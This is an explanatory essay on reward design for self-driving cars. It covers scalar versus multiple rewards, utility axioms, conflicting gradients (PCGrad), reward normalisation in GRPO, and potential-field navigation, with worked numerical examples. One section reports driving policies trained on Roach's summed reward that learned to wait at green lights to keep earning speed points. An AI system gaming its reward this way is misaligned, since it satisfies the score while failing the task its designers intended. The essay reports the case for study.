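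Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one reward, and argue that solving the general problem would solve the special cases too. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. A method that handles lists can therefore handle single rewards, but not the other way round. They accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation and learning knowledge.

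They also point out that separate scores make it easier to change one's mind. Suppose a city decides that cars may cross a solid line after waiting a minute. A car that has learnt only from a blended score has no record of which points came from the law and which from progress, so it has to learn again. A car that kept the scores apart could have learnt several policies in advance, each suited to a different trade-off, and could switch to another at once. Their strongest objection is that, mathematically, a weighted sum can never select certain policies that no other available policy dominates.

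### Rush, stay or creep

Suppose the car has three ways to deal with the parked van, each with an invented score out of ten for progress and for safety. It can rush past (10, 0), stay behind the van (0, 10), or creep out slowly while it checks the opposite lane (4, 4). None of the three dominates another. Give progress a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, and the totals are:

rush = 10w
stay = 10(1 − w)
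creep = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the better of rushing and staying always scores at least 5. Creeping never has the highest score, whatever the weights. A designer who finds the car too cautious and raises w a little at a time will see no change until w passes 0.5, and then the car will rush.

On a graph of safety against progress, the straight line from rush to stay runs through (5, 5), and creep lies below it. Vamplew and colleagues say that such policies lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting gives them the highest score. If creeping scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

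A defender of weighted sums could reply that the car can toss a coin before each trip, then rush on heads and stay on tails. Its average scores would be (5, 5), both better than creeping's. Creeping would then be a dominated policy, so nothing is lost if a weighted sum never selects it.

But a passenger takes trips one at a time. Suppose she values each trip by its worse score, because she wants neither a fast trip that terrifies her nor a safe one that never arrives. Rushing and staying behind the van are then both worth 0 to her, so the coin toss gives her 0 every time, while creeping gives her 4. She and the defender disagree about whether to value each trip before averaging or to average the scores first.

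| Plan | Average progress, safety | Sum with equal weights | Worse of the two averages | Average of each trip's worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Creep | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging first works well for fuel, because a litre saved tomorrow offsets a litre wasted today. It also works for a city that counts collisions per year. It works much less well for a passenger who has missed a flight, because an earlier quick journey doesn't make up for it.

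A single number can still serve the passenger who cares about the worse score. The designer scores each completed trip by the lower of its two totals and trains the car to maximise the average score across trips. Creeping gets the highest average. However, this score is hard to hand out step by step. Suppose the first half of a trip earned 5 points for progress and none for safety, and the second half can add 5 points to either. Adding progress gives totals of 10 and 0, for a score of 0, while adding safety gives 5 and 5, for a score of 5. If the first half had earned 5 points for safety instead, adding progress would be better. The right reward for the second half therefore depends on the first half, but a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current situation and action.

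### Is any crash risk worth taking?

Economists had studied what a single number can express long before anyone trained a car. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one number, averaged over the possible outcomes, can represent a person's preferences among gambles if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third gamble C. The continuity axiom covers three gambles where A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. It requires some probability p for which

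p·A + (1 − p)·C is exactly as good as B

Let A be a safe arrival, B a car that stays parked, and C a crash. Continuity then requires an indifference point, a crash risk of 1 − p at which driving and parking are equally good. Under a strict priority for safety, no such point exists, because no gain in progress justifies any added crash risk. Driving is better if p is exactly 1, since the car arrives with no added risk, but parking is better for any p below 1.

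A larger crash penalty lowers the indifference point, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. An infinite penalty does, but then every policy with any crash risk scores minus infinity, so the score no longer distinguishes a car that crashes once a century from one that crashes daily.

This could count against the single number or against strict priority, but for crash risk it seems to count mostly against strict priority. Under strict priority, progress matters only between policies with exactly the same crash risk, and real policies rarely match that closely. The car would stay parked whenever it could. If it had to go, it would take an hour longer to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision. Hardly anyone travels that way, even among people who say that safety comes first.

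The violation alone doesn't prove that strict priority is irrational. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to utilities with several dimensions. Someone with a strict priority can still rank every pair of gambles without their preferences forming a cycle. The objection to strict priority is how it would make a car behave, and this objection is weaker where the car can fully meet the top condition. For example, a car can always stay off roads that are closed to traffic and still have many choices to make based on its other conditions.

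People who put safety first may really mean a limit, so that the car keeps the crash risk below some level and then makes what progress it can. Limits can break the axioms too, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example. Here is a driving version with invented numbers, where the car may average at most 2 crashes per million trips:

| Plan | Crashes per million trips | Progress | Within the limit? |
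|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | yes |
| B | 3 | 9 | no |
| Half A, half C | 1.5 | 5 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 2 | 7 | yes |

C is a cautious plan with 1 crash per million trips and 5 points of progress. A alone is better than B alone, because B breaks the limit. But B mixed with C is better than A mixed with C, which violates independence. The preference is less obviously at fault here. A regulator might set a limit on a fleet's average crash rate and accept that cautious trips leave room for riskier ones. But a pedestrian who meets the car on a plan B trip would have reason to object.

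Completeness is also a strong requirement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up the idea that some goals are incomparable or have no common measure. A city council may be unable to say whether saving a passenger two minutes is worth frightening a cyclist. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent council would accept the trade if it saved one more second, and this council probably wouldn't.

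### What can a reward express?

If preferences do satisfy the four axioms, a single reward can express them, provided it can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues construct this reward by setting it, at each step, to the change in utility. For the passenger who cares about the worse score, each step's reward is the change in the lower of the two running totals. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a real system may not have.

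A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Write u for utility, t for a step, and A and B for two ways the trip might continue after it. The axiom requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

for some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it may not otherwise change how they compare. The passenger's preference breaks this rule. From a fresh start, adding (5, 0) and adding (0, 5) are both worth 0, so the difference between them is 0. After a step that earned (5, 0), the difference is 5, and no factor turns 0 into 5.

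Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold. Their proof interprets the hypothesis so that goals are preferences among probability distributions over finite histories, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. They discuss a taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and conclude that any goal that several rewards can express but one cannot must violate at least one axiom. When only the fifth fails, the designer can sometimes restore a single reward by basing it on a fuller description of the situation, as they note for one risk-averse goal. In the passenger's case, adding the running totals to the description would be enough.

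Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found limits of this kind. They considered three sorts of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trips. They proved that each sort includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a driving version of one of their abstract examples, a car goes round a loop with two junctions, and its owner wants it to give way at exactly one of them but doesn't mind which. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies best must make giving way and going first equally good at each junction. Giving way at both junctions is then also best, which the owner doesn't want.

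The proofs assume a finite number of situations, a fixed discount factor and policies that don't randomise, and they don't consider how hard a reward is to learn from. Under those assumptions, Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for cars that drive in more than one town.

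Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of policies that don't randomise, some set of Markov rewards can characterise it. That would include the owner's junctions. The paper gives no algorithm for checking when its conditions hold.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several conditions. These include strict priority, judging a policy by its worst return, and maximising one return while keeping another above a limit. They proved that if any single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For rules of this kind, a more complex formula for the reward at each step therefore gains nothing over well-chosen weights. No weights reproduce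 the three rules named here, except in degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy already respects.

Judged by the worse of its two averages, the coin toss scores 5, while always rushing and always staying each score 0. A weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both of them. With equal weights all three score 5, and with any other weights either rushing or staying scores higher than the coin toss.

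The theorem depends on Skalse and Abate's definition of expressing a task, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. They show that if a designer only needs one particular policy to score highest, a Markov reward can achieve this for any policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current situation. For example, a reward that gives a point for creeping could make creeping score highest. But the designer would have to know beforehand that creeping was right, and finding that out was the purpose of training. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

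For the same reason, a very large crash penalty can imitate strict priority over a short list of policies. Suppose any two policies on the list either have equal crash risk or differ by at least one in a million, and their progress differs by at most 10 points. Then any crash penalty above 10 million gives the strict order. Skalse and Abate's ranking also covers policies that randomise, and their crash risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no penalty is large enough for all of them.

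Their second theorem concerns aversion to risk. Most people can understand preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can build such a curve into the total for a trip. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trip in the same order, their totals differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems have. It also covers every conceivable sequence of situations, including impossible ones, so there can be exceptions in a particular known environment.

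Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent aversion to risk still holds in their set-up, because the reward comes from the environment and may depend on the whole history. A reward given at the end of the trip, equal to the square root of the points earned, would be enough. Much of the dispute comes from the two sides meaning different kinds of reward. Vamplew and colleagues' point about strict priority also stands, because even a reward that depends on the whole trip has to satisfy continuity.

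Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, which depends on what a system could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. For the car passing the van, the equivalent is to always be able to get back into its lane before an oncoming vehicle arrives. A designer who knows the road can express this with an ordinary reward that penalises positions from which the car couldn't get back in time. But those positions change with the speed of the traffic and the length of the van. Skalse and Abate prove that if an instruction really depends on what the system could do, no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment.

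Some driving researchers already keep the scores apart during training. In *EvaDrive*, by Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), a planner proposes many paths and a second network scores each one separately on conditions such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The system keeps the paths that no other path dominates and samples evenly from them to guide the next round of proposals. At the van, creeping would survive this filter. Jiao and colleagues assert, but do not prove, that single rewards hide trade-offs. Their main evidence is itself a single score, 94.9 on the first version of NAVSIM. That is only 0.9 points ahead of TrajHF, a planner whose developers fine-tuned it on human feedback with the kind of single-reward method that Jiao and colleagues criticise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of separate scores, because *EvaDrive* also refines its paths over several rounds. The car must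 also follow one path in the end. Jiao and colleagues vary the weights on the conditions to produce different driving styles, and if a weighted sum made the final choice at the van, creeping would still lose.

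## What do conflicting success conditions do to training?

Even if a score ranks every policy correctly, training may not find a good policy. Training changes a network through many small steps, and each step affects how well the network meets every success condition. When the conditions require different steps, performance on one can get worse while performance on another improves, and a car may end up hardly driving at all.

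### When a step improves progress and harms comfort

A driving network has many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each success condition, an algorithm can calculate a gradient, which lists how strongly a small increase in each parameter would improve that condition. A step along the gradient improves the condition fastest.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and its gradients are (3, 1) for progress and (−1, 0.5) for comfort. Increasing the first parameter improves progress but harms comfort, while increasing the second improves both. An algorithm that adds the two scores with equal weights follows the sum of the gradients, (2, 1.5). To estimate what this does to each condition, multiply the step by the condition's gradient, entry by entry, and add the results:

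progress: 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 7.5
comfort: 2 × (−1) + 1.5 × 0.5 = −1.25

The algorithm really takes a small fraction of this step, so the changes are smaller in proportion, but comfort still gets worse.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. In this example it is 135 degrees. Conflicting gradients differ from contra-indicative impulses, which occur at a particular moment on the road. An algorithm usually averages its gradients over a batch of many situations. If progress and comfort agree in most of them, the averaged gradients may not conflict, even though the two conditions favour opposite actions behind the van. Gradients can also conflict when no single situation sets the two conditions against each other. The same parameters affect how the car merges and parks, so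 a change that speeds up merging may make parking jerky.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. For gradients g1 and g2 that conflict, it replaces g1 with

g1 − (g1·g2 / |g2|²) × g2

and treats g2 in the same way. The dot product g1·g2 is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −2.5, and the squared lengths are 10 for progress and 1.25 for comfort. The new gradients are therefore

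progress: (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0.5) = (1, 2)
comfort: (−1, 0.5) + 0.25 × (3, 1) = (−0.25, 0.75)

They add up to (0.75, 2.75), which improves both conditions:

| Method | Step | Change in progress | Change in comfort | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1.5) | +7.5 | −1.25 | +6.25 |
| PCGrad | (0.75, 2.75) | +5 | +0.625 | +5.625 |

PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. With more than two conditions, it compares each gradient with the others in random order.

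The last column shows what is lost by using PCGrad. If the designer wants the highest total, the plain sum is the better direction for a very small step, and a temporary loss of comfort may not matter. Yu and colleagues agree that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own. They expect harm when, in addition, one gradient is much longer than the other and the scores curve sharply as the parameters change. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because gradients are accurate only close to the current parameters, the step improves the dominant condition less than the gradients predict and worsens the other more.

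"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that, for two conditions, PCGrad's step gives a better total than a step along the plain sum of the gradients if the conflict, the difference in length, the curvature and the step size are all large enough. The worked example doesn't meet these requirements, because at an angle of 135 degrees one gradient would have to be more than about four times as long as the other, and it is only 2.8 times as long. PCGrad may still do better there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

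PCGrad can also stop too early. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), each points directly against the other, so PCGrad removes both and the network stops changing. The plain sum is (1, 0), so training on it would continue. Changing the weights on the two conditions wouldn't restart PCGrad, because that would only change the gradients' lengths. Yu and colleagues reply that exact opposition is unlikely in practice, since each batch gives a slightly noisy estimate of the gradients.

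### Do plain sums do as well?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. Two groups then checked whether such comparisons were fair to training on plain sums.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several other specialised methods with a sum in which every task has a weight of 1. The tests covered image recognition, street scenes and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. No specialised method consistently beat the sum. The specialised methods were also slower, because most need a separate gradient for each task. On a benchmark for predicting 40 attributes from photographs of celebrities, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum. On 50 robot tasks, one training run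 took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

Kurin and colleagues got these results from the sum by adding standard techniques from single-task training. For the image tasks, they mainly used regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. For the robots, they also stored more past experience and rescaled the rewards. They suspect that PCGrad did better in an earlier comparison because the plain sum was run without rescaled rewards. They also think the specialised methods work partly as regularisation. One such method, GradDrop, randomly drops gradient entries according to whether their signs conflict. A version that dropped entries regardless of sign did about as well, so the gain probably didn't depend on resolving conflicts.

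Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* by varying the weights. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, with the share of French examples ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. This produced a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages. The results of PCGrad and the other specialised methods all fell on that curve, so a weighted sum could match each of them.

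The worked example shows why this might happen. PCGrad's step of (0.75, 2.75) equals 1.25 times the progress gradient plus 3 times the comfort gradient. A weighted sum with 2.4 times as much weight on comfort as on progress points in the same direction. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad always gives the shorter one the larger extra weight. These weights could change at every step, but Xin and colleagues plotted them during training and found that they barely moved in most runs, which makes PCGrad behave much like a weighted sum with fixed weights that nobody chose.

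The two critiques disagree about the explanation. If specialised methods worked as regularisation, they should help most where a network has few training examples. Xin and colleagues tested this by pairing French, which had 41 million examples, with Romanian, which had about 600,000. One weighting, about 0.3 to 0.7, gave the best results on new sentences in both languages. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. On this evidence, well-chosen weights mattered more than any regularisation the specialised methods provided.

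Xin and colleagues also found that a deeper network was a better use of the extra computing. Calculating separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Training a network four times as deep with a plain sum ran at about the same speed and improved results in both languages. They warn that small tuning choices can make one method appear better than another. Searching over a coarse grid of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as rerunning the same set-up with different random numbers.

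Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that plain sums may do worse in settings they didn't test, and driving could be one of them. Most of the evidence on PCGrad concerns separate tasks that share a network, whereas the conditions on a drive all judge the same action. A large enough translation model can get better at both French and Chinese because it produces them for different requests. But a car behind a van can't pull out and stay put at the same time, however large its network is.

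*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) comes closer to that case. It splits a robot's ordinary summed reward back into its terms. A second network, called a critic, estimates the future return on each term, which gives each term its own gradient. A version of PCGrad then resolves conflicts between the gradients, using priorities among the terms. The paper argues that adding the rewards first hides these conflicts from the designer. A designer who ends up using a plain sum could still use the separate gradients to see which terms conflict.

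Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ on whether to combine the losses into a single score. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps the weighted sum and tries to explain why some weights work better than others. It trained with 19 sets of weights, measured how far the gradients conflicted and whether one task dominated, and uses such measures to guide the choice of weights. *SIMS* (2026) also prefers a single score, because separate gradients take so much memory and computing. But it replaces the linear sum, which can miss some trade-offs, just as a weighted sum could never select creeping past the van. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) argues that simply adding the losses is often not enough, and tests PCGrad as one remedy.

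The latest paper, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (October 2026), reports that its method, MOSEL, beats both ordinary single-score training and specialised methods on simple two-task problems without extra computation. The benchmarks include Multi-MNIST and the celebrity photographs, where Kurin and colleagues found that specialised methods had no clear advantage over a well-regularised sum. The new result so far lacks an independent test with equally careful tuning, which it needs. For a driving team, trying several sets of weights is still the less demanding first step, and the evidence for resolving conflicts between gradients comes more from robots than from these image benchmarks.

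### Why some cars waited at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues found a more serious training failure when they retrained Roach, the earlier driving policy with many terms in its reward. Roach's reward adds up points for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculate. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a car that stands still there keeps earning points for its speed.

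In the simulator, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learnt to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, and a car earns one point for each second at exactly the right speed. A beginner that drives on, but badly, might average 0.5 points a second. Waiting through every green light averages 50/60, or 0.83. A skilled driver could earn nearly 1 point a second by driving on, but to become skilled, the beginner first has to score less than it would by waiting.

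This is a local optimum: every small change to the policy lowers the score, even though a very different policy would score higher. With these invented numbers, the speed reward conflicts with progress only while the car drives badly. Many of the real cars eventually lost the habit, but Jaeger and colleagues noticed that the finished policy still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to catch the next red one.

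They compared Roach's reward with their own simpler one at two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of samples the algorithm averages for each training step. The figures are CARLA driving scores averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | 256 samples per step | 1,024 samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many added terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
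| Simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the larger size, cars trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which earned the points for position and orientation but not those for speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but hadn't learnt to steer. Speed and position conflict for a car that can't steer, because moving forward takes it out of its lane, but they hardly conflict once it can.

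The simple reward for one step is

r = RC × p1 × p2 × ... × pn − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each p is the factor for one lesser fault (1 if the car isn't committing it), and T is the single point lost when a collision or running a red light ends the drive. If speeding has a factor of 0.5, a car that covers 0.2 per cent of the route while speeding earns 0.1 points. A stationary car earns nothing, however well it is positioned in its lane. Since a route is worth 100 points at most, no car can collect points indefinitely by waiting.

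Jaeger and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between reward terms that are added together stop training from scaling up. The results in the table fit that explanation, but the rewards also differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the trade-offs. Roach's reward gives detailed feedback at every step, based on rules that are sometimes wrong. The simple reward gives little guidance, multiplies its penalties and ends the drive after any serious infraction. An experiment that multiplied Roach's terms, or added the simple reward's few terms, would show more clearly which difference matters.

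Changing the batch size may also have affected more than the noise in the gradients. The researchers enlarged the batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates. If the total amount of driving stayed the same, the cars had only a quarter as many updates. The simple reward did better under the same change, so fewer updates can't be the whole explanation, but Roach's reward may have needed a different learning rate. In another of the researchers' tests, raising only the learning rate cut Roach's score from 22 to 2. Xin and colleagues found in translation that a poor setting can be mistaken for a fault in the method.

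A policy trained with the simple reward on 300 million samples, using a mini-batch of 16,384, scored 64, compared with 31 for a similar policy trained on 10 million samples. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 73 on the same test, but it received information about coming hazards that no real perception system supplies. It also drove at an average of 12.5 kilometres per hour, compared with 16.4 for the trained car, so some of its safety may have come from going slowly.

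The simple reward doesn't remove the need to weigh success conditions. The designer still picks the factors, and the discount factor determines how many points the car loses by waiting. Suppose the road beside the parked van is worth 1 point, crossing the solid line has a factor of 0.5, and the rest of the trip is now worth 20 points. If each second of delay shrinks all future points by 1 per cent, waiting loses about 0.2 points a second and crossing loses 0.5. The car should then wait only if the van will leave within about two and a half seconds, even though the designer never put a weight on delay.

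Jaeger and colleagues also had to add a term when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Its simulations continue after the car finishes its route, when the car can earn no more points from the simple reward. They therefore added a constant bonus for every moment the car avoids infractions. With that change, their policy scored 91.3 out of 100 in traffic that follows its recorded paths and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car.

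Another system, GIGAFLOW, shows that a reward with many components can also work at a large scale. It varies the reward weights widely during training and gives them to the network as an input, so one network learns to drive under many trade-offs. Developers then choose the weights that produce the best driving. According to Jaeger and colleagues, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on nuPlan's reactive traffic after training on a trillion samples, while their own best policy scored 93.1 after a billion. They estimate that the two needed similar amounts of computing, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster. Learning with trade-offs between reward terms may take more data, but it is evidently possible.

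*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) applied a reward of the same form to a car that drives from camera images, whereas Jaeger and colleagues' policy received exact information about its surroundings. The model first learned to imitate expert driving, and reinforcement learning on 100 million samples then corrected its planned paths. On the same set of CARLA routes, its driving score rose from 18.4 after imitation alone to 39.9 after reinforcement learning, and the average share of a route it completed rose from 21 to 47 per cent.

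Shi and colleagues didn't compare the reward with an additive one, so the gain is evidence for reinforcement learning but not for this particular formula. Their results on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, also show that a higher overall score can come with lower scores on individual measures. SimLingo, an earlier system trained by imitation, scored 85.1 overall, and the version of their system built on the same language model scored 85.9. That version was much better at giving way (69 per cent against 53), but worse at handling traffic signs (68 against 83) and slightly less comfortable. Its traffic-sign score was lower even though the reward ends a drive when the car runs a red light or a stop sign, and the comparison doesn't show why.

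### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Adding reward terms can also make driving better. Abouelazm and colleagues tested this at simulated intersections without traffic lights. They trained three policies with the same network and number of training steps. The first was rewarded only for making progress and following traffic rules. The second also had reward terms for comfort and driving style (staying near the middle of the lane and close to a target speed). The third added a risk term, which penalises the car for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles and requires larger distances at higher speeds.

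Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles the researchers placed in the scene, as a share of the maximum. The figures are percentages of test drives.

| Density | Outcome | Progress and rules | With style and comfort | With risk as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reached the goal | 34.2 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.5 | Left the road | 23.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | Collided | 42.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
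| 1.0 | Reached the goal | 21.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 |
| 1.0 | Left the road | 16.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| 1.0 | Collided | 61.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 |

At the lower traffic density, the style and comfort terms almost eliminated driving off the road. Collisions also fell, while the average speed rose from 2.75 to 3.26 metres per second. The policy trained only on progress and rules therefore made less progress and was less safe. Some of the added terms are shaping rewards, which seem to have helped the car learn to steer. In dense traffic, the added terms stopped the car leaving the road but didn't reduce collisions.

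The risk term then cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent at the lower density, but the share of cars leaving the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 per cent. The car probably learnt to swerve away from other vehicles and sometimes swerved too far. A car that avoids a crash also drives for longer and so has more chances to leave the road, but that can't explain much of the increase, because the policy without the risk term finished 64 per cent of its drives and almost never left the road.

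The weights make this plausible. At each step, the risk term can subtract up to 1 point for being too close to something, while the lane-keeping term subtracts only 0.125 points for being a full lane's width off centre. Leaving the road carries a penalty of 50 points, more than the 37.5 for a collision at half the maximum speed. But that penalty comes only once the car has left the road, while the risk penalty begins well before a collision. The step-by-step terms therefore favour moving away from the other car, even though leaving the road has the larger final penalty.

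Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase in cars leaving the road in dense traffic a necessary trade-off. Their experiment shows a trade-off with one set of weights, but not that it was necessary. Even the best policy failed on more than a quarter of its drives at the lower traffic density, so there was probably room to reduce both kinds of failure. A penalty that grows as the car nears the edge of the road is an obvious thing to try. Overall, the risk term still helped, since collisions fell by 16 percentage points and cars leaving the road rose by 7, though whether that is a good exchange also depends on what lies beside the road.

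### What normalising a sum can erase

Information about conflicts can also be lost between calculating the reward and updating the model. Yang and colleagues describe how developers of driving models have borrowed methods from language-model training, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model produce a group of answers for one situation, such as several paths past the van. It scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages each path.

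Suppose a path gets one point for being safe and one for being comfortable, and each group contains two paths. In the first group, one path meets neither condition and the other is safe but uncomfortable, so the sums are 0 and 1. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. In the second group, one path meets neither condition and the other meets both, so the sums are 0 and 2. Their average and standard deviation are both 1, which also gives advantages of −1 and +1. Training therefore favours a path that meets one condition exactly as strongly as a path that meets both.

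*APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, describes this as distinct combinations of rewards collapsing into identical advantages. *Decomposer* (2026), which converts written music into computer programs, points to a related problem. A reward that varies much more than the others can dominate the sum, even when the designer gave the others substantial weights. For example, a progress score that ranges over 50 metres would easily outweigh a comfort score between 0 and 1.

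Both papers use a remedy from *GDPO* (January 2026), which normalises each reward separately before adding the results. In the first group, the safety scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1. The comfort scores are both 0, so they contribute nothing, and the totals are −1 and +1. In the second group, safety and comfort each contribute −1 and +1, so the totals are −2 and +2. A final normalisation across the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. It rescales both groups together, so the second group's advantages remain twice as large as the first's.

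*GDPO* reports that this produces more distinct advantages in all its experiments. When language models learnt to call software tools, it also led to better results on both rewards, one for the correct format and one for the correct call. The paper was testing its own method, however, and none of the experiments involved driving. A model can also satisfy both of these rewards at once, which makes them an easier case than a car behind a van, where making progress conflicts with obeying the law.

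Separate normalisation can erase a difference that the plain sum keeps. Suppose one path is safe and scores 1 for safety and 0.98 for comfort, while the other crashes and scores 0 for safety and 1.00 for comfort. The sums are 1.98 and 1.00, so GRPO correctly favours the safe path. With separate normalisation, the safe path gets +1 for safety and −1 for comfort, and the crashing path gets the reverse. Both totals are 0 because the 0.02 difference in comfort now counts as much as the crash.

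Larger groups make this less likely. If only one path in eight crashes, its normalised safety score is about −2.6, which a small advantage in comfort can't easily offset. The designer can also apply weights after normalising, and a weight of 10 on safety would put the two paths back in the right order. But these weights apply to differences relative to whatever paths the model produced, rather than to crashes, metres or seconds, so the amount of comfort that offsets a crash changes from one group to the next.

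## What does a car do when two conditions call for opposite actions?

A trained car can take only one action at a time. When two conditions favour opposite actions, what happens depends on how the software combines them and on any rules engineers wrote for difficult moments. Robots and self-driving cars have gone wrong at such moments in four main ways. Opposing responses can cancel out, so that the vehicle stops or heads straight for an obstacle. The software may find no acceptable action and freeze. It may suppress an alarm that turns out to be real, or apply a sensible rule where it doesn't fit. Some of the best-known cases were not conflicts between success conditions, though they look like it without the records of how the software classified the scene.

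### When a push and a pull cancel out

The potential field method, an early way to steer a robot, treats the goal as pulling the robot and every obstacle as pushing it away. The robot moves in the direction of the total force. Suppose the goal pulls with a constant force of 1, and an obstacle straight ahead pushes back with a force of 4/d², where d is its distance in metres. At 4 metres the push is only 0.25, so the robot moves forward. At 1 metre the push is 4, so the robot backs away. The forces balance at 2 metres, where 4/d² = 1, and a slow robot stops there without reaching its goal.

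Giving progress more weight doesn't get the robot past the obstacle. With a pull of 4 instead of 1, it stops 1 metre away instead of 2. To get past, it needs a sideways force. A single post would supply one as soon as the robot drifted off centre, because the push would then point partly to the side, but a wide obstacle may not supply one. The parked van would push the car back while the solid line and the kerb pushed it from either side, and the car could stay there until the van left.

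Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested the method on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The software divided CARMEL's map into 10-centimetre cells and calculated a repulsive force from each cell near the robot. The force increased with the estimated likelihood that the cell contained an obstacle and decreased with the square of the distance. They switched off the sensors and entered the obstacles by hand so that every run was the same.

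They found that a robot can get trapped in a dead end, and that it may turn away from a doorway it could fit through. One door post pushes the robot left and the other pushes it right, so those pushes cancel. Both posts also push it backwards, away from the opening, and those pushes add up. If their combined backward push is stronger than the pull of the goal, the robot turns away.

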